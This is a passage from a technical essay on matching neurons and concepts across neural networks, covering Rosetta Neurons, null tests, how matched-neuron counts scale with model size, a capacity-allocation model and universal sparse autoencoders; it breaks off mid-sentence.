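With K = 1, the rule keeps a pair only if each neuron is the other's best match. Along the rows, d₁ is the best match for both g₁ and g₂, and d₃ is the best match for g₃. Down the columns, g₁ is the best match for both d₁ and d₂, and g₃ is the best match for d₃. The rule therefore keeps g₁–d₁ and g₃–d₃. It drops g₂–d₁, whose correlation is 0.7, because d₁ correlates more strongly with g₁. It keeps g₃–d₃, whose correlation is only 0.4, because it ranks partners and sets no minimum correlation.

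The one-to-one matching that Li and colleagues used on AlexNet pairs every neuron in the way that maximises the total correlation. Here it would instead pair g₁ with d₂, g₂ with d₁ and g₃ with d₃, for a total of 1.7. That splits up g₁ and d₁, the most correlated pair in the table. Matching by mutual nearest neighbours always keeps the most correlated pair and leaves some neurons unmatched.

With K = 2, the rule considers each neuron's top two partners and keeps five pairs: g₁–d₁, g₁–d₂, g₂–d₁, g₂–d₂ and g₃–d₃. It recovers g₂–d₁ but also admits g₂–d₂, which scores 0.3. It rejects g₃–d₂ because d₂ scores higher with both g₁ and g₂. A larger K is useful when several neurons in one network respond to the same thing, since more than one of them can match the same neuron in the other network, but it also admits weaker pairs.

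### How many pairs would chance produce?

The best-buddies rule comes from template matching, the task of finding a patch of one image in another. In *Best-Buddies Similarity*, Oron, Dekel and colleagues (2016) treat the patch and each candidate region as sets of points, each with a position and features such as colour. They score a region by the fraction of its points that form mutual nearest neighbours with points in the patch. Points on the object usually form such pairs, while points on a changed background usually don't, so the score can still pick out the right region.

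*Rosetta Neurons* cites an earlier version of this work for the result that two points are most likely to be mutual nearest neighbours when they come from the same distribution. It concludes that the rule discards noisy matches. This asks more of the result than it can give. Oron and colleagues prove it for points drawn independently along a single dimension. For two large sets of equal size, with densities f and g, the expected fraction of points that find a partner approaches

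∫ f(p)g(p) / (f(p) + g(p)) dp.

If the densities are identical, this is one half. Two sets of 1,000 independent points would therefore give about 500 mutual pairs, although no point in either set has a true counterpart in the other. A high score shows that the sets are alike as a whole, which is enough to find an image patch, but not that any particular pair belongs together. Oron and colleagues warn that the pairs are "not necessarily semantically correct".

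Mutual matches also appear in a table of random correlations. Suppose each network has 1,000 neurons and every correlation is an independent random number. With K = 1, an entry is a mutual match if it is the largest of the 1,999 entries in its row and column, which happens with probability 1 in 1,999. The table has a million entries, so we should expect about 500 mutual matches even though none of the neurons really correspond.

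Real correlations aren't independent, so this is not an estimate for actual networks. But it shows that we can't interpret a match count without a null test, which runs the same procedure where no real correspondence can exist. *Rosetta Neurons* does not report one. In the follow-up, Dravid and colleagues scrambled the inputs so that the two networks' activations no longer lined up, and found only about 20 to 100 matches with K = 1. Their networks had at least about 40,000 neurons, so the chance rate was far below one half.

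This is reassuring, but the newer test used transformers and a smaller K, so it doesn't establish the rate for the GANs in the earlier study. It also scrambled positions along with images, which destroys any shared layout. For generators that nearly always put the subject in the middle, a better test would shuffle the images but keep every value in its original position. Any remaining matches would come from the layout alone.

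### Joining several networks through the generator

To compare more than two models, the researchers match the same generator separately with each discriminative model, D₁ to D_M. They then join the pairs that share a generator neuron:

R(G, D₁, …, D_M) = all sets (j, k₁, …, k_M) for which (j, kᵢ) is in BB(G, Dᵢ) for every i.

The method keeps a generator neuron only if it has a match in every model. This should remove most accidental matches if they are independent across models. For example, if one generator neuron in ten had an accidental match in each model, only one in 100,000 would have one in all five. But accidental matches can also be systematic. A generator neuron that is active over the middle of every image may well have a match in every model.

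The procedure compares each discriminative model's neurons with the generator's, but not with those of the other discriminative models. Two neurons that both correlate with the same generator neuron don't necessarily correlate with each other. If generator neuron j correlates at 0.7 with neurons k₁ and k₂ from two discriminative models, the correlation between k₁ and k₂ could be anywhere from −0.02 to 1. If both correlations are 0.9, it must be at least 0.62. The correlation between k₁ and k₂ would be easy to measure directly, because all the discriminative models take in the same images. The procedure also misses any feature that all the discriminative models have a neuron for but the generator does not.

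Joining the pairs produces many near duplicates. With K = 5, one generator neuron can have up to five partners in each of five models, giving up to 3,125 combinations. Several generator neurons may also respond to similar features, such as edges or faces. The researchers therefore match the generator with itself, using the set BB(G, G; K), and put two Rosetta neurons in the same cluster if their generator neurons are mutual nearest neighbours. They count each cluster as one concept.

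A larger K tends to add concepts by admitting more matches, but it also tends to merge concepts by linking more generator neurons to each other. Neither the matching nor the clustering requires a minimum correlation. The number of concepts therefore depends partly on how finely the procedure divides them.

### The dictionaries of shared concepts

The table lists the eight models in *Rosetta Neurons*. StyleGAN2 appears in two versions, one for cats and one for horses.

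| Model | Type | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Convolutional, class labels | ImageNet |
| DINO-ResNet50 | Convolutional, no labels | ImageNet |
| DINO-ViT | Transformer, no labels | ImageNet |
| MAE | Transformer, no labels | ImageNet |
| CLIP-ResNet50 | Convolutional, paired text | WebImageText |
| BigGAN | Generator | ImageNet |
| StyleGAN-XL | Generator | ImageNet |
| StyleGAN2 | Generator | LSUN cats or LSUN horses |

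With 1,600 generated images and K = 5, the researchers typically found around 50 concepts per dataset. They call the list a dictionary. Each entry gives the matched neurons for one concept in every model, with their activation maps on a few example images. For ImageNet, they present dictionaries for single classes, such as the Briard (a breed of sheepdog), goldfish, church and espresso.

The dictionary for the tench, a freshwater fish, has concepts for the fish and also for a person's head, hand and shirt. It also has concepts that are harder to treat as objects, such as contour, shading and skin tone. Matching found these without a predefined list of concepts. An earlier method, Network Dissection, compares activation maps with regions that people or another network have already labelled, so it would have missed any of these concepts that weren't on its list.

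Some matched neurons are at similar depths in different models. The published version of *Rosetta Neurons* gives the locations of four concepts from the cat dictionary. The neuron for the colour red is in layer 0 of the DINO transformer and layer 1 of MAE. Neurons for the other three concepts are in layers 6, 8 and 10 of the DINO transformer and layers 7, 11 and 9 of MAE. Four examples can't establish a rule, but they fit the usual picture in which simple features such as colour come early. None of the four concepts has the same layer number in both transformers, which is why the search has to cover all layers.

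It is unclear how stable the dictionaries are. When Dravid and colleagues varied the number of images for a diffusion model and an open version of CLIP, the set of matches did not stabilize until 50,000 images, about thirty times as many as in the 2023 study. A dictionary for a single class may need fewer because it covers a narrower range of images. One could test this by generating another 1,600 images of the same class and counting how many of the matches reappear.

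### Names and the missing tongue

The researchers number the concepts and then identify each one from its activation maps on several images. A person who sees a map light up on three dogs' mouths will naturally think of a tongue or a mouth, but the same maps might also fit "something pink below something dark". A few examples often aren't enough to show which description is right, and people may not notice the images that would. Researchers can partly address this by using the generator to produce new images that activate a matched pair, as they did with the neuron that seemed to respond to a hat.

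The researchers report one clear failure. A concept in the Briard dictionary activates on the dog's tongue, but in one example image the tongue is not visible, and the neurons in StyleGAN-XL and DINO-ResNet50 still activate where it would normally be. The researchers suggest that the neurons may respond to the usual surroundings of a tongue, and they cite this as an example of the risk of spurious correlations.

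This case casts doubt on the neurons' name more than on their match. Both neurons are active in the same place on the same image, which is what the method measures, so this image would raise their correlation. The mistake was to assume that they detect tongues, when they might detect the lower part of a dog's muzzle, where the tongue is in most of the other pictures. More images of Briards wouldn't necessarily help if nearly all of them show the tongue. A better test would use pairs of images that differ only in whether the mouth is open.

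Adding more networks to the comparison can make a match look more convincing without making the neurons' name more accurate. If the networks learned from similar pictures, they may all have learned the same shortcut, such as detecting a watermark.

### What agreement across designs establishes

The matches rule out some simple explanations. DINO and MAE learned without labels, so their neurons for heads and hands cannot have come from training to predict human categories. The matches also include transformers, so they cannot depend entirely on convolution. Some neurons in the GANs, which were trained to produce images, match neurons in networks trained to describe them.

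The researchers conclude that certain visual concepts are inherent in the natural world, and that different models can learn them regardless of task or architecture. Shared training data is a competing explanation for the matches. Six of the eight models learned from ImageNet, so a dictionary for one of its classes may partly reflect the habits of the people who took those photographs. For example, hands and shirts are not part of a tench, but they would belong in its dictionary if people tend to photograph the fish while holding it.

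The cat and horse dictionaries are better evidence against this explanation. Their generators were trained on LSUN, CLIP on images and text from the web, and the other discriminative models on ImageNet, so a peculiarity of one dataset is unlikely to produce a match across all three. However, the datasets consist largely of photographs that people chose to take and share, usually with the subject in full view and near the middle. The matches could reflect how people take photographs as well as what the world looks like. Testing networks trained on very different images, such as footage from fixed wildlife cameras, would help separate these two influences.

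We also can't tell from the study how much each difference between models matters, because several change at once. Some pairs allow cleaner comparisons. ResNet50 and DINO-ResNet50 have the same architecture and training images but different tasks, while DINO-ResNet50 and DINO-ViT have the same task and images but different architectures. If we knew how many neurons each of these models shared with the same generator, we could begin to estimate the separate effects of task and architecture. The paper instead reports the joined dictionaries, which include only what all the models have in common.

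Fifty concepts are also few compared with the size of these networks. One matched neuron in MAE is number 2,949 in its layer, and MAE has at least 11 other layers. Even if each concept includes several neurons, the dictionaries probably cover only a small part of each network.

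## How the number of matched neurons changes with model size

Each dictionary in *Rosetta Neurons* held about fifty concepts, which cover only a small part of the networks involved. Larger networks might have a larger or smaller share of their neurons in common. In GPT-2 Small, 4.16% of neurons were universal, compared with about 1.3% in GPT-2 Medium, which suggests a smaller share, but two sizes can't establish a trend. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid and colleagues matched neurons in language models with up to about 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and in vision models with up to about 5 billion. Larger models had more matched neurons, but these made up a smaller share of the total.

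### The models

The language models came from four families, Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5, each with similar designs in several sizes. Every run compared models of about the same size from different families, such as Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, which have 6.9 and 6.7 billion parameters. Fourteen runs compared two models and seven compared three. The researchers left out models that were trained further after the initial next-token prediction, such as chat assistants. They recorded MLP neurons on 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, scientific papers, code and other text.

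As in the 2023 study, the vision runs matched a generator with one or two discriminative models. The discriminative models were OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP), DINOv2 (a successor to DINO) and Pixio, which learned by predicting pixels. The generators were one-step diffusion transformers, which turn noise into a finished image in a single pass. An ordinary diffusion model runs many times per image, so each neuron has a different activation map at every step. A single pass gives each neuron one map per image, and steering the generator later means tracing changes back through only one step. Each run used up to 50,000 images and K = 1, compared with 1,600 images and K = 5 in 2023.

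The vision runs vary in model family as well as size. The three smallest generators belong to one family, while the two largest, at 1.6 and 4 billion parameters, come from two others. The language runs isolate the effect of size better because the same two families, Pythia and OPT, can be compared at six sizes. All the Pythia models also learned from the same mixture of data and the same number of tokens.

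### Lining up tokens and patches

Computing a correlation requires two lists of equal length, with corresponding entries describing the same piece of input. Language models from different families don't produce such lists because each family has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Dravid and colleagues therefore treat the text as a string of bytes, with each token covering a run of bytes. They keep only the token boundaries that both tokenizers share, and average each neuron's activations over the tokens between one shared boundary and the next.

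Suppose one tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", and the other splits it into "un", "happi" and "ness". They share a boundary after "un", so the word gives two aligned positions, and the second model's activations on "happi" and "ness" are averaged. If the first tokenizer had instead produced "unhapp" and "iness", they would share no boundary inside the word, so the whole word would be one position for both models.

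Averaging loses some detail. A neuron with a value of 6 on "ness" and 0 on "happi" gets a 3 for the pair, which may weaken its correlation with a similar neuron in the other model. But the tokenizers in a series such as Pythia–OPT stay the same across sizes, so this loss shouldn't produce a trend by itself.

Vision transformers have the same problem with patches. An image 224 pixels wide gives a 14 by 14 grid with 16-pixel patches and a 16 by 16 grid with 14-pixel patches. The researchers discard any tokens that don't correspond to a patch, then enlarge the smaller grid to match the larger one by bilinear interpolation, as in the 2023 study. For both language and vision models, they then look for mutual nearest neighbours with K = 1.

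### Growth with an exponent of 0.5 to 0.7

The number of matches M followed a power law in the number of neurons N:

M = c × Nᵃ,

where c is a constant and the exponent a was between about 0.5 and 0.7, depending on the models. An exponent of 1 would mean that matches grow in proportion to neurons. With an exponent of 0.6, ten times the neurons give 10^0.6, or about four, times the matches. The matched share is M divided by N, so it changes by a factor of 4/10 and falls to about 40% of what it was. If a network with 100,000 neurons had 2,000 matches, or 2%, one with a million neurons would have about 8,000, or 0.8%.

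| Exponent | Matches with 10 times the neurons | Matched share | Matches with 100 times the neurons | Matched share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 32% of before | 10 times as many | 10% of before |
| 0.6 | 4.0 times as many | 40% of before | 16 times as many | 16% of before |
| 0.7 | 5.0 times as many | 50% of before | 25 times as many | 25% of before |

The difference between these exponents matters when models differ greatly in size. With 100 times as many neurons, an exponent of 0.7 gives about two and a half times as many matches as an exponent of 0.5.

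A model's parameter count grows faster than its neuron count, so matches grow even more slowly when measured against parameters. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) approximates a language model's parameter count as proportional to its width squared times its depth. The number of neurons is proportional to width times depth. Doubling both width and depth therefore gives eight times the parameters but only four times the neurons. If the number of matches grows as the number of neurons to the power of 0.6, it increases about 2.3 times.

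The GPT-2 figures fit the finding that the share of matched neurons falls with model size, but not the finding that their number rises. In GPT-2 Small, 4.16% of the 36,864 MLP neurons were universal, or about 1,530, while GPT-2 Medium had 1,253 universal neurons out of 98,304. An exponent of 0.6 would predict 1.8 times as many in Medium as in Small. The most likely reason for the difference is the definition of a match. Gurnee and colleagues required a neuron's correlation to exceed that of a random mixture by 0.5, whereas mutual nearest neighbours need no minimum correlation, so two neurons can remain each other's best match even when their correlation falls below a cutoff. Whether larger networks have a larger number of matched neurons may therefore depend on how high a correlation a match requires.

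Using K = 1 could also lower the exponent. If one network has three neurons for the same thing and the other has two, the rule will usually keep just one pair. If larger networks contain more near duplicates, the matched share would fall even if all those neurons had good counterparts. Dravid and colleagues tried larger values of K on the runs between Pythia and OPT and between diffusion models and OpenCLIP. They found more pairs, but the exponents stayed within a narrow range below 1. That makes duplicates a less likely explanation, though a fixed K would miss a growing share of the matches if the groups of duplicates grow with the network.

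### Could the method produce the trend?

The number of matched neurons might rise with model size simply because a larger network offers more candidates for each neuron. Dravid and colleagues checked this by running the same procedure on untrained networks of different sizes, and did not find the same trend. The control was needed because earlier work on image classifiers had found that untrained networks could have a higher average correlation than trained ones.

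They also shuffled the inputs by putting one model's recorded positions in random order for each pair of models. They did this three times at every size and matched the neurons again each time. Each neuron kept the same activation values, including any rare and very large ones, but those values no longer lined up with the other model's. Only 20 to 100 matches remained, and the number did not increase steadily with size.

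The shuffle destroys matches between language-model neurons that respond only to a token's position in the text, just as it destroys any shared layout in images. Swapping whole documents while keeping each token's position would show how many matches are of this kind.

The amount of text used for matching may also bias the exponent. The researchers matched Pythia-6.9B with OPT-6.7B on between 1,000 and 100 million tokens, and the set of matches became steadily more stable as the sample grew. They chose 10 million tokens to balance stability against computing time, since matching two of the largest models takes eight GPUs about a day. A neuron that fires once in a million tokens fires only ten times in 10 million, too few for a reliable correlation. If larger models have more of these neurons, the sample will miss more of their matches, and the exponent will be too low. Repeating the smallest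 and largest runs on 100 million tokens would show whether the sample size affects the exponent.

The vision runs use generated images. In the check against real photographs, generated images gave 93% as many matches, with an overlap of about 0.8. If photographs gave 100 matches, generated images would give 93, and about 86 of those would be among the original 100. This effect is modest, but the researchers measured it on only two fairly small models, OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and DINOv2 ViT-B/14. An error that was the same at every model size would leave the exponent unchanged, but the check doesn't show whether the error grows with model size.

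In both Pythia and OpenCLIP, matched neurons appeared at many depths, but their distribution across layers was not consistent across model sizes. Pythia-6.9B had a concentration of matches in its early layers, but not all the other sizes did. The trend therefore doesn't come from a single part of the network, such as the layers nearest the input.

### DINOv3 does not follow the trend

DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, is a clear exception. When Dravid and colleagues matched it with the diffusion models, the number of matches didn't rise steadily with size, although it had for DINOv2. They point to DINOv3's training, which adds constraints that push the intermediate layers to keep some of their statistics from earlier in training. They suspect that this changes how features line up with neurons.

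This is plausible but untested. Training the same network at several sizes, with and without the constraint, would show whether the trend returns. The exception still matters, because it is one of only four families of discriminative vision models in the study. It also shows that a large, high-quality network doesn't always follow the power law, and that the training method can matter even between two versions of the same system.

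### Which tokens a neuron affects

Dravid and colleagues also report that matched neurons become more selective as models grow, while the others remain unselective or become less selective. They call this the Neuron Polarization Effect. They relied on indirect measures because nobody knows the true features of a real network.

For language models, they compared each neuron's outgoing weights with the direction that raises the score of each token in the vocabulary. The comparison is a cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Each neuron then has one value per token. The researchers summarised these values by their excess kurtosis,

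mean[((x − μ) / σ)⁴] − 3,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the values. A bell curve scores 0. The fourth power gives great weight to extreme values, so a neuron with strong effects on a few tokens gets a high score. If a neuron had the same positive similarity to one token in ten and none to the rest, it would score about 5. With one token in a hundred, it would score about 95.

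In Pythia, the average score of the matched neurons rose with model size, while the average for the other neurons fell slightly and stayed near zero. OPT and Qwen2.5 showed the same overall pattern. This is good evidence that the neurons' output weights differ, but it doesn't test what makes the neurons fire. A neuron can respond to only one thing and still score near zero if it passes the information to later layers instead of directly raising any token's score. A few neurons with very high scores can also pull up the average. Medians would show whether the typical matched neuron had changed.

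### GPT-5.4 as a judge of images

Vision models have no vocabulary to project onto, so the researchers asked GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to judge the neurons. For each neuron, they selected the 20 images with the highest average activation out of 50,000. They showed GPT-5.4 these images with maps of where the neuron was active, and asked whether a single visual feature explained all 20. At each model size, GPT-5.4 judged five separate sets of 100 matched neurons and five sets of unmatched ones.

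As OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the diffusion models increased in size, GPT-5.4 labeled a larger share of their matched neurons monosemantic and a smaller share of their unmatched ones. When the researchers showed it more images, GPT-5.4 labeled fewer neurons monosemantic, but the gap between matched and unmatched neurons stayed about the same from 2 to 50 images.

The researchers tested the judge's reliability with a prediction task. The judge saw a neuron's top 20 images and then ten new ones without activation maps. Five of the new images were the next most activating, and five came from the bottom half of the ranking. The judge had to pick out the five that activated the neuron. Its accuracy was 0.79, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Of the images it picked, 87% were correct, and it found 70% of the activating ones.

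This shows that GPT-5.4 can usually identify what a neuron responds to, but not that it is right when it calls a neuron monosemantic. For example, if a neuron responds to both dogs and clocks, GPT-5.4 could identify both and predict the new images perfectly, yet still wrongly call the neuron monosemantic. The prediction task also used only the smallest OpenCLIP model, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 is equally reliable at every model size.

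The top 20 images are also a narrow sample. A neuron may respond most strongly to one thing and more weakly to several others, and its top images would then show only the first. Whether a neuron counts as monosemantic also depends on how broadly we define a feature. Dravid and colleagues point out that a neuron for cats and dogs has one meaning if the feature is "mammal" and two if each species is a separate feature. They therefore use these measures to compare groups of neurons, not to count the truly monosemantic ones, which seems right.

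Matched neurons may become more selective with model size partly because a smaller share of neurons is matched, but this can't also explain why unmatched neurons become less selective. Suppose that matching always picks the most selective neurons, and that the mix of selective and unselective neurons is the same at every size. If the matched share fell from, say, 5% to 2%, the matched group's average selectivity would rise without any change in the neurons. But the neurons that were no longer matched would join the unmatched group and raise its average too.

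### Larger models share more neurons for code and mathematics

The matched neurons also shift towards specialised text. For each matched neuron in Pythia, the researchers took the 20 passages from the Pile that activated it most and sorted them by source into code, mathematics, formal and scientific writing, general prose, and conversation. They divided each group's share of the passages by its share of all the tokens. Code makes up about 12% of the tokens, so a result of 2 would mean that 24% of the top passages were code.

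As the Pythia models grew, code and mathematics became more prominent among the matched neurons, while general prose and conversation declined. Qwen2.5 showed the same shift. Random samples of 1,000 unmatched neurons did not, which suggests that the shift is specific to matched neurons. Larger Pythia models seeing more code can't explain it, since all the Pythia models trained on the same data. The shift is also visible in single neurons, including one in Pythia-6.9B that responds to JavaScript selectively enough to be used as a data filter.

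The evidence for mathematics is narrower than for code because it all comes from one collection of exercises. A neuron that recognised the layout of those exercises would count as a mathematics neuron. Even so, the overall shift is consistent with small networks sharing neurons for common features and larger ones adding neurons for rarer features.

### A model of limited capacity

Dravid and colleagues turn this account into a mathematical model. The model treats training as dividing a limited supply of clean neurons among a long list of features in the most useful way. The exponent follows from how quickly the features' usefulness falls along the list.

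**Importance.** Rank the features from the most to the least useful, and let the importance of the feature at rank r be

w(r) = C / r^β, with β greater than 1.

If β is 2, the second feature is worth a quarter as much as the first, and the tenth a hundredth as much. One source for this assumption is *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which treats a network's knowledge as a set of separate skills, learned in order of how often they are useful. If the frequency of use falls as a power of rank, the loss falls as a power of model size, which is what researchers observe. In the newer model, a feature's importance depends on both how often it appears and how much it helps with predictions.

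A feature's **isolation**, s, measures how cleanly a single neuron represents it. Each neuron's ratio is the variance that comes from the feature divided by the variance that comes from everything else, including a fixed amount of noise. The highest ratio in any neuron is s. If 80% of a neuron's variance comes from the feature, that neuron's ratio is 4.

Isolation determines how well neurons match. Suppose two networks each have a neuron for the same feature, with isolation s₁ and s₂, and the other contents of the two neurons are unrelated. Their correlation is then

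1 / √((1 + 1/s₁)(1 + 1/s₂)),

or s/(1 + s) if both have the same isolation. An isolation of 1 gives a correlation of 0.5, and an isolation of 4 gives 0.8. The model counts a feature as matched if its isolation is at least some threshold τ, which must be greater than 1. Two features can't both pass in the same neuron, because each would have to contribute more variance than the other. The number of matched features is therefore also the number of matched neurons.

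If a feature and the noise both follow bell curves, reading the feature from its best neuron reduces our uncertainty about it (its variance) from 1 to 1/(1 + s), where s is the isolation. The uncertainty halves when the isolation reaches 1, halves again at 3, and halves a third time at 7. Each halving adds the same benefit but requires a larger increase in isolation than the one before, so the benefit grows logarithmically. The total benefit to the network is the sum over all features of w(r) × log(1 + s(r)).

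The model assumes that the average variance per neuron has a fixed limit, which is roughly true of networks that keep their activations at a standard scale. The total variance is then at most proportional to the number of neurons, N. Each isolation score compares a feature's variance with a noise level that doesn't shrink, so the scores can't add up to more than κN, where κ is a constant.

**The best allocation.** A small increase in the isolation of feature r adds w(r)/(1 + s(r)) to the total benefit. At the best allocation, this gain must be equal for every feature that has any isolation, or moving some from one to another would improve the total. Let r₀ be the cutoff rank, where isolation reaches zero. The gain there is simply w(r₀), so 1 + s(r) = w(r)/w(r₀), which gives

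s(r) = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for ranks up to r₀, and 0 beyond it.

When r₀ is large, the sum of these scores is roughly proportional to r₀^β. This sum must equal the budget κN, so r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β). The last rank that passes the threshold is r₀/(1 + τ)^(1/β), a fixed fraction of r₀, so the number of matches also grows as N^(1/β).

A small example with β = 2 makes the cost visible. The table shows the isolation of selected features for two cutoffs.

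| Feature's rank | Isolation with cutoff 10 | Isolation with cutoff 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 399 |
| 2 | 24 | 99 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total over all ranks | 145 | 618 |

With a threshold of 3, five features pass in the first case and ten in the second. Doubling the matches takes 4.3 times the budget, and so 4.3 times as many neurons. Most of the extra budget makes the top features cleaner instead of adding new ones. For larger cutoffs the ratio approaches 4, so the number of matches grows roughly as the square root of the number of neurons (an exponent of 1/2).

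A different threshold changes the number of matches by about the same factor at every size, so it does not change the exponent. This agrees with the finding that changing K hardly affected the exponents. The model also predicts polarisation. The average isolation of matched features grows as N^((β − 1)/β), so for β = 1.67 it increases by a factor of 2.5 when the network has ten times as many neurons. The total isolation of unmatched features grows only as N^(1/β), while their number grows almost in proportion to N, so their average isolation falls towards zero.

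### Where β comes from

Dravid and colleagues infer β from the match counts. An exponent of 0.6 implies that β is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and the range from 0.5 to 0.7 implies values between 2 and about 1.4. They did not measure the importance of features in these models separately, so the agreement between 1/β and the observed exponent is not a successful prediction. Nor is growth slower than the number of neurons, which follows from assuming that β is greater than 1. If β were less than 1, the same calculation would give growth in proportion to N, provided the features didn't run out. Polarisation is a better test because the researchers measured it without using the match counts to set any value.

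β would be hard to estimate independently. Michaud and colleagues used gradients to divide a language model's behaviour into skills, and tentatively found that how often these skills are used roughly follows a power law. This supports the assumed power-law shape, but the skills aren't features of single neurons. Liu and colleagues found that token frequency falls with rank as a power law with an exponent close to 1. If importance were the same as token frequency, matches would grow almost in proportion to neurons, which they don't. But tokens aren't features either, and a rare feature may matter a great deal when it appears.

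The curve of loss against model size may not help estimate β. In the toy model that Liu and colleagues studied, the loss depends on feature frequencies if the network represents only the most common features. If it represents all features in superposition, the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to width for a wide range of frequency patterns. Language models seem to be in this second state, so very different values of β could produce similar loss curves.

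### What the simulations add

The derivation counts features above a threshold, while the experiments count mutual nearest neighbours, with no threshold. Dravid and colleagues used simulations to check that the two counts behave alike. They built pairs of artificial networks with 1,024 to 131,072 neurons and set the features' isolation scores according to the theory. They gave both networks in a pair the same feature values on 10,000 inputs, but mixed different interference and noise into each network's neurons. They then ran their usual matching procedure.

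For six values of β between 1.5 and 3, the number of matches grew with an exponent close to 1/β. The isolation of matched and unmatched neurons also changed at about the predicted rates. The exponents changed by at most about 0.05 when the researchers varied the budget, the number of inputs or the number of features.

The simulations show that the matching procedure would recover the right exponent if networks divided their capacity as the theory describes. They don't test whether real networks divide it this way, because Dravid and colleagues set the allocation by hand and trained no networks. They say that deriving the allocation from the training process is still to be done.

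The theory assumes that a network has more features than neurons, but the exponent barely changed in simulations with half as many features as neurons. The derivation only needs the list of features to extend beyond the cutoff. The paper cites Liu and colleagues in support of the assumption, since they found superposition in the same four families of language models. Their evidence covers about fifty thousand tokens in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. It doesn't show that features outnumber neurons, because GPT-2 Medium alone has 98,304 MLP neurons.

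### An assumption that decides the exponent

The budget limits the average variance of the neurons but, more importantly, not the variance of any single neuron. In the example with β = 2, the top feature takes 99 of the 145 units. With β = 1.67, it would take nearly half the budget of even a very large network, so its neuron's variance would grow in proportion to the size of the network.

Suppose instead that no neuron could exceed a fixed variance, so that isolation had a maximum S, greater than the threshold τ. The best allocation would keep the same form but stop at S for the top features, and the leftover budget would go to less important features. The total would then be proportional to r₀ instead of r₀^β, so the number of matches would grow in proportion to N for any β. Matches therefore grow more slowly than N only if importance falls steeply and the isolation of the best neurons has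 no upper limit.

This gives a way to test the theory without knowing β. For a given feature, 1 + s should grow in proportion to the number of neurons. A pair that correlates at 0.80 has an isolation, s, of 4. In networks with ten times the neurons, the same feature should have an isolation of 49, and the pair should correlate at 0.98. If the best correlations level off well below 0.98 as models grow, the slow growth in matches needs another explanation.

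One possible explanation is that larger networks align fewer of their features with single neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this misalignment can make neurons polysemantic without any superposition, as in the earlier example of network B. If misalignment became more common with size, the matched share would fall even without superposition, and matching single neurons couldn't distinguish between the two causes.

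## Training one dictionary of concepts for several networks

Matching single neurons can miss concepts that two networks share but spread differently over their neurons, as networks A and B did with their two features. Some researchers therefore break activations into concepts first and compare those. They can do this separately for each network and then look for matches, or train a single dictionary to describe all the networks at once. Joint training gives much higher agreement scores, but some of that agreement is produced by the training itself.

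### Rosetta concepts in video transformers

Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, found concepts in each network separately. Video transformers cut a video into small blocks of space and time and process them as a sequence. For each attention head in each layer, the method

- groups neighbouring blocks with similar activations into connected regions that extend through time, about 12 per video;
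- averages the activations in each region and clusters the regions across 30 videos, so that each cluster is one concept;
- hides large random sets of concepts, thousands of times, and averages the effect on performance to score each concept's importance. (Hiding one concept at a time had little effect, because attention heads often duplicate each other's work.)

Each concept then covers a set of blocks B across the videos. The score for a group of concepts from D networks is their intersection over union,

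R = |B₁ ∩ … ∩ B_D| / |B₁ ∪ … ∪ B_D|,

or the number of blocks that all the concepts cover divided by the number that at least one covers. Kowal and colleagues kept only the most important 15% of concepts in each network and required R to exceed 0.15. They called the surviving groups Rosetta concepts, after Rosetta neurons. To save time, they compared pairs first and built larger groups only from concepts that passed. This loses nothing, because adding a network can only shrink the intersection and enlarge the union.

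The comparison covered four networks. TCOW learned to track hidden objects in synthetic videos. Two versions of VideoMAE learned from videos of people handling objects, one with action labels and one without. InternVideo learned from video and images paired with text. Forty groups of four concepts passed. Their average R was 0.171, compared with 0.006 for all possible groups. Four concepts of equal size would score 0.17 if all four had 45% of their blocks in common and no other overlap, so these matches are far from exact.

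The comparison with 0.006 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter admits only groups above 0.15 and their average had to exceed that whatever the networks had learned. A null test would shuffle the videos between networks and count how many groups still pass. Some would probably pass, because many shared concepts in early layers only mark a region of the frame and a stretch of time.

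In the middle layers, all four networks had concepts that followed individual objects, and all except TCOW had concepts that followed hands. In deeper layers, three networks had a concept for a container before an object dropped into it. Matching on raw position wouldn't easily explain these concepts, since objects move. The method does not easily capture concepts that are not confined to one place, and the computation needed to compare groups grows quickly with the number of networks.

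### How a sparse autoencoder finds concepts

A sparse autoencoder learns its concepts by gradient descent. It has an encoder, which turns a layer's activation vector a into a code z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activations from the code. In the TopK version,

z = TopK(W(a − b)) and â = zD,

where W and b are learned weights, and TopK keeps the K largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Each row of D is a dictionary entry, a direction in the layer's activation space. Training minimises the distance between a and its reconstruction â. An older version replaces TopK with ReLU and an L1 penalty on the code.

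The dictionary usually has several times as many entries as the layer has neurons, but each input is allowed to use only a few of them. An entry is therefore most useful if it represents something that tends to appear or disappear as a unit. If the features in networks A and B are usually absent, a sparse autoencoder can learn an entry for the first feature in both networks. The entry points along one neuron in A, (1, 0), and between two neurons in B, (0.71, 0.71), but it is active on the same inputs in both.

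The entries in a dictionary of concepts are in an arbitrary order, just as the neurons in a network are. Researchers can train a dictionary for each network separately and then search for matching entries, or train the dictionaries together so that matching entries have the same number.

### One code that reconstructs three models

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one dictionary of 6,144 entries on the final layers of three vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP (which, like CLIP, learned from images paired with text) and a vision transformer (ViT) trained on ImageNet labels. The models share one code, but each model i has its own encoder Eᵢ and decoder Dᵢ because the models' activations are in different spaces.

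At each training step, the researchers pick one model at random, encode a batch of its activations Aᵢ, and use that single code to reconstruct the activations of all three models for the same images. The loss is the total error,

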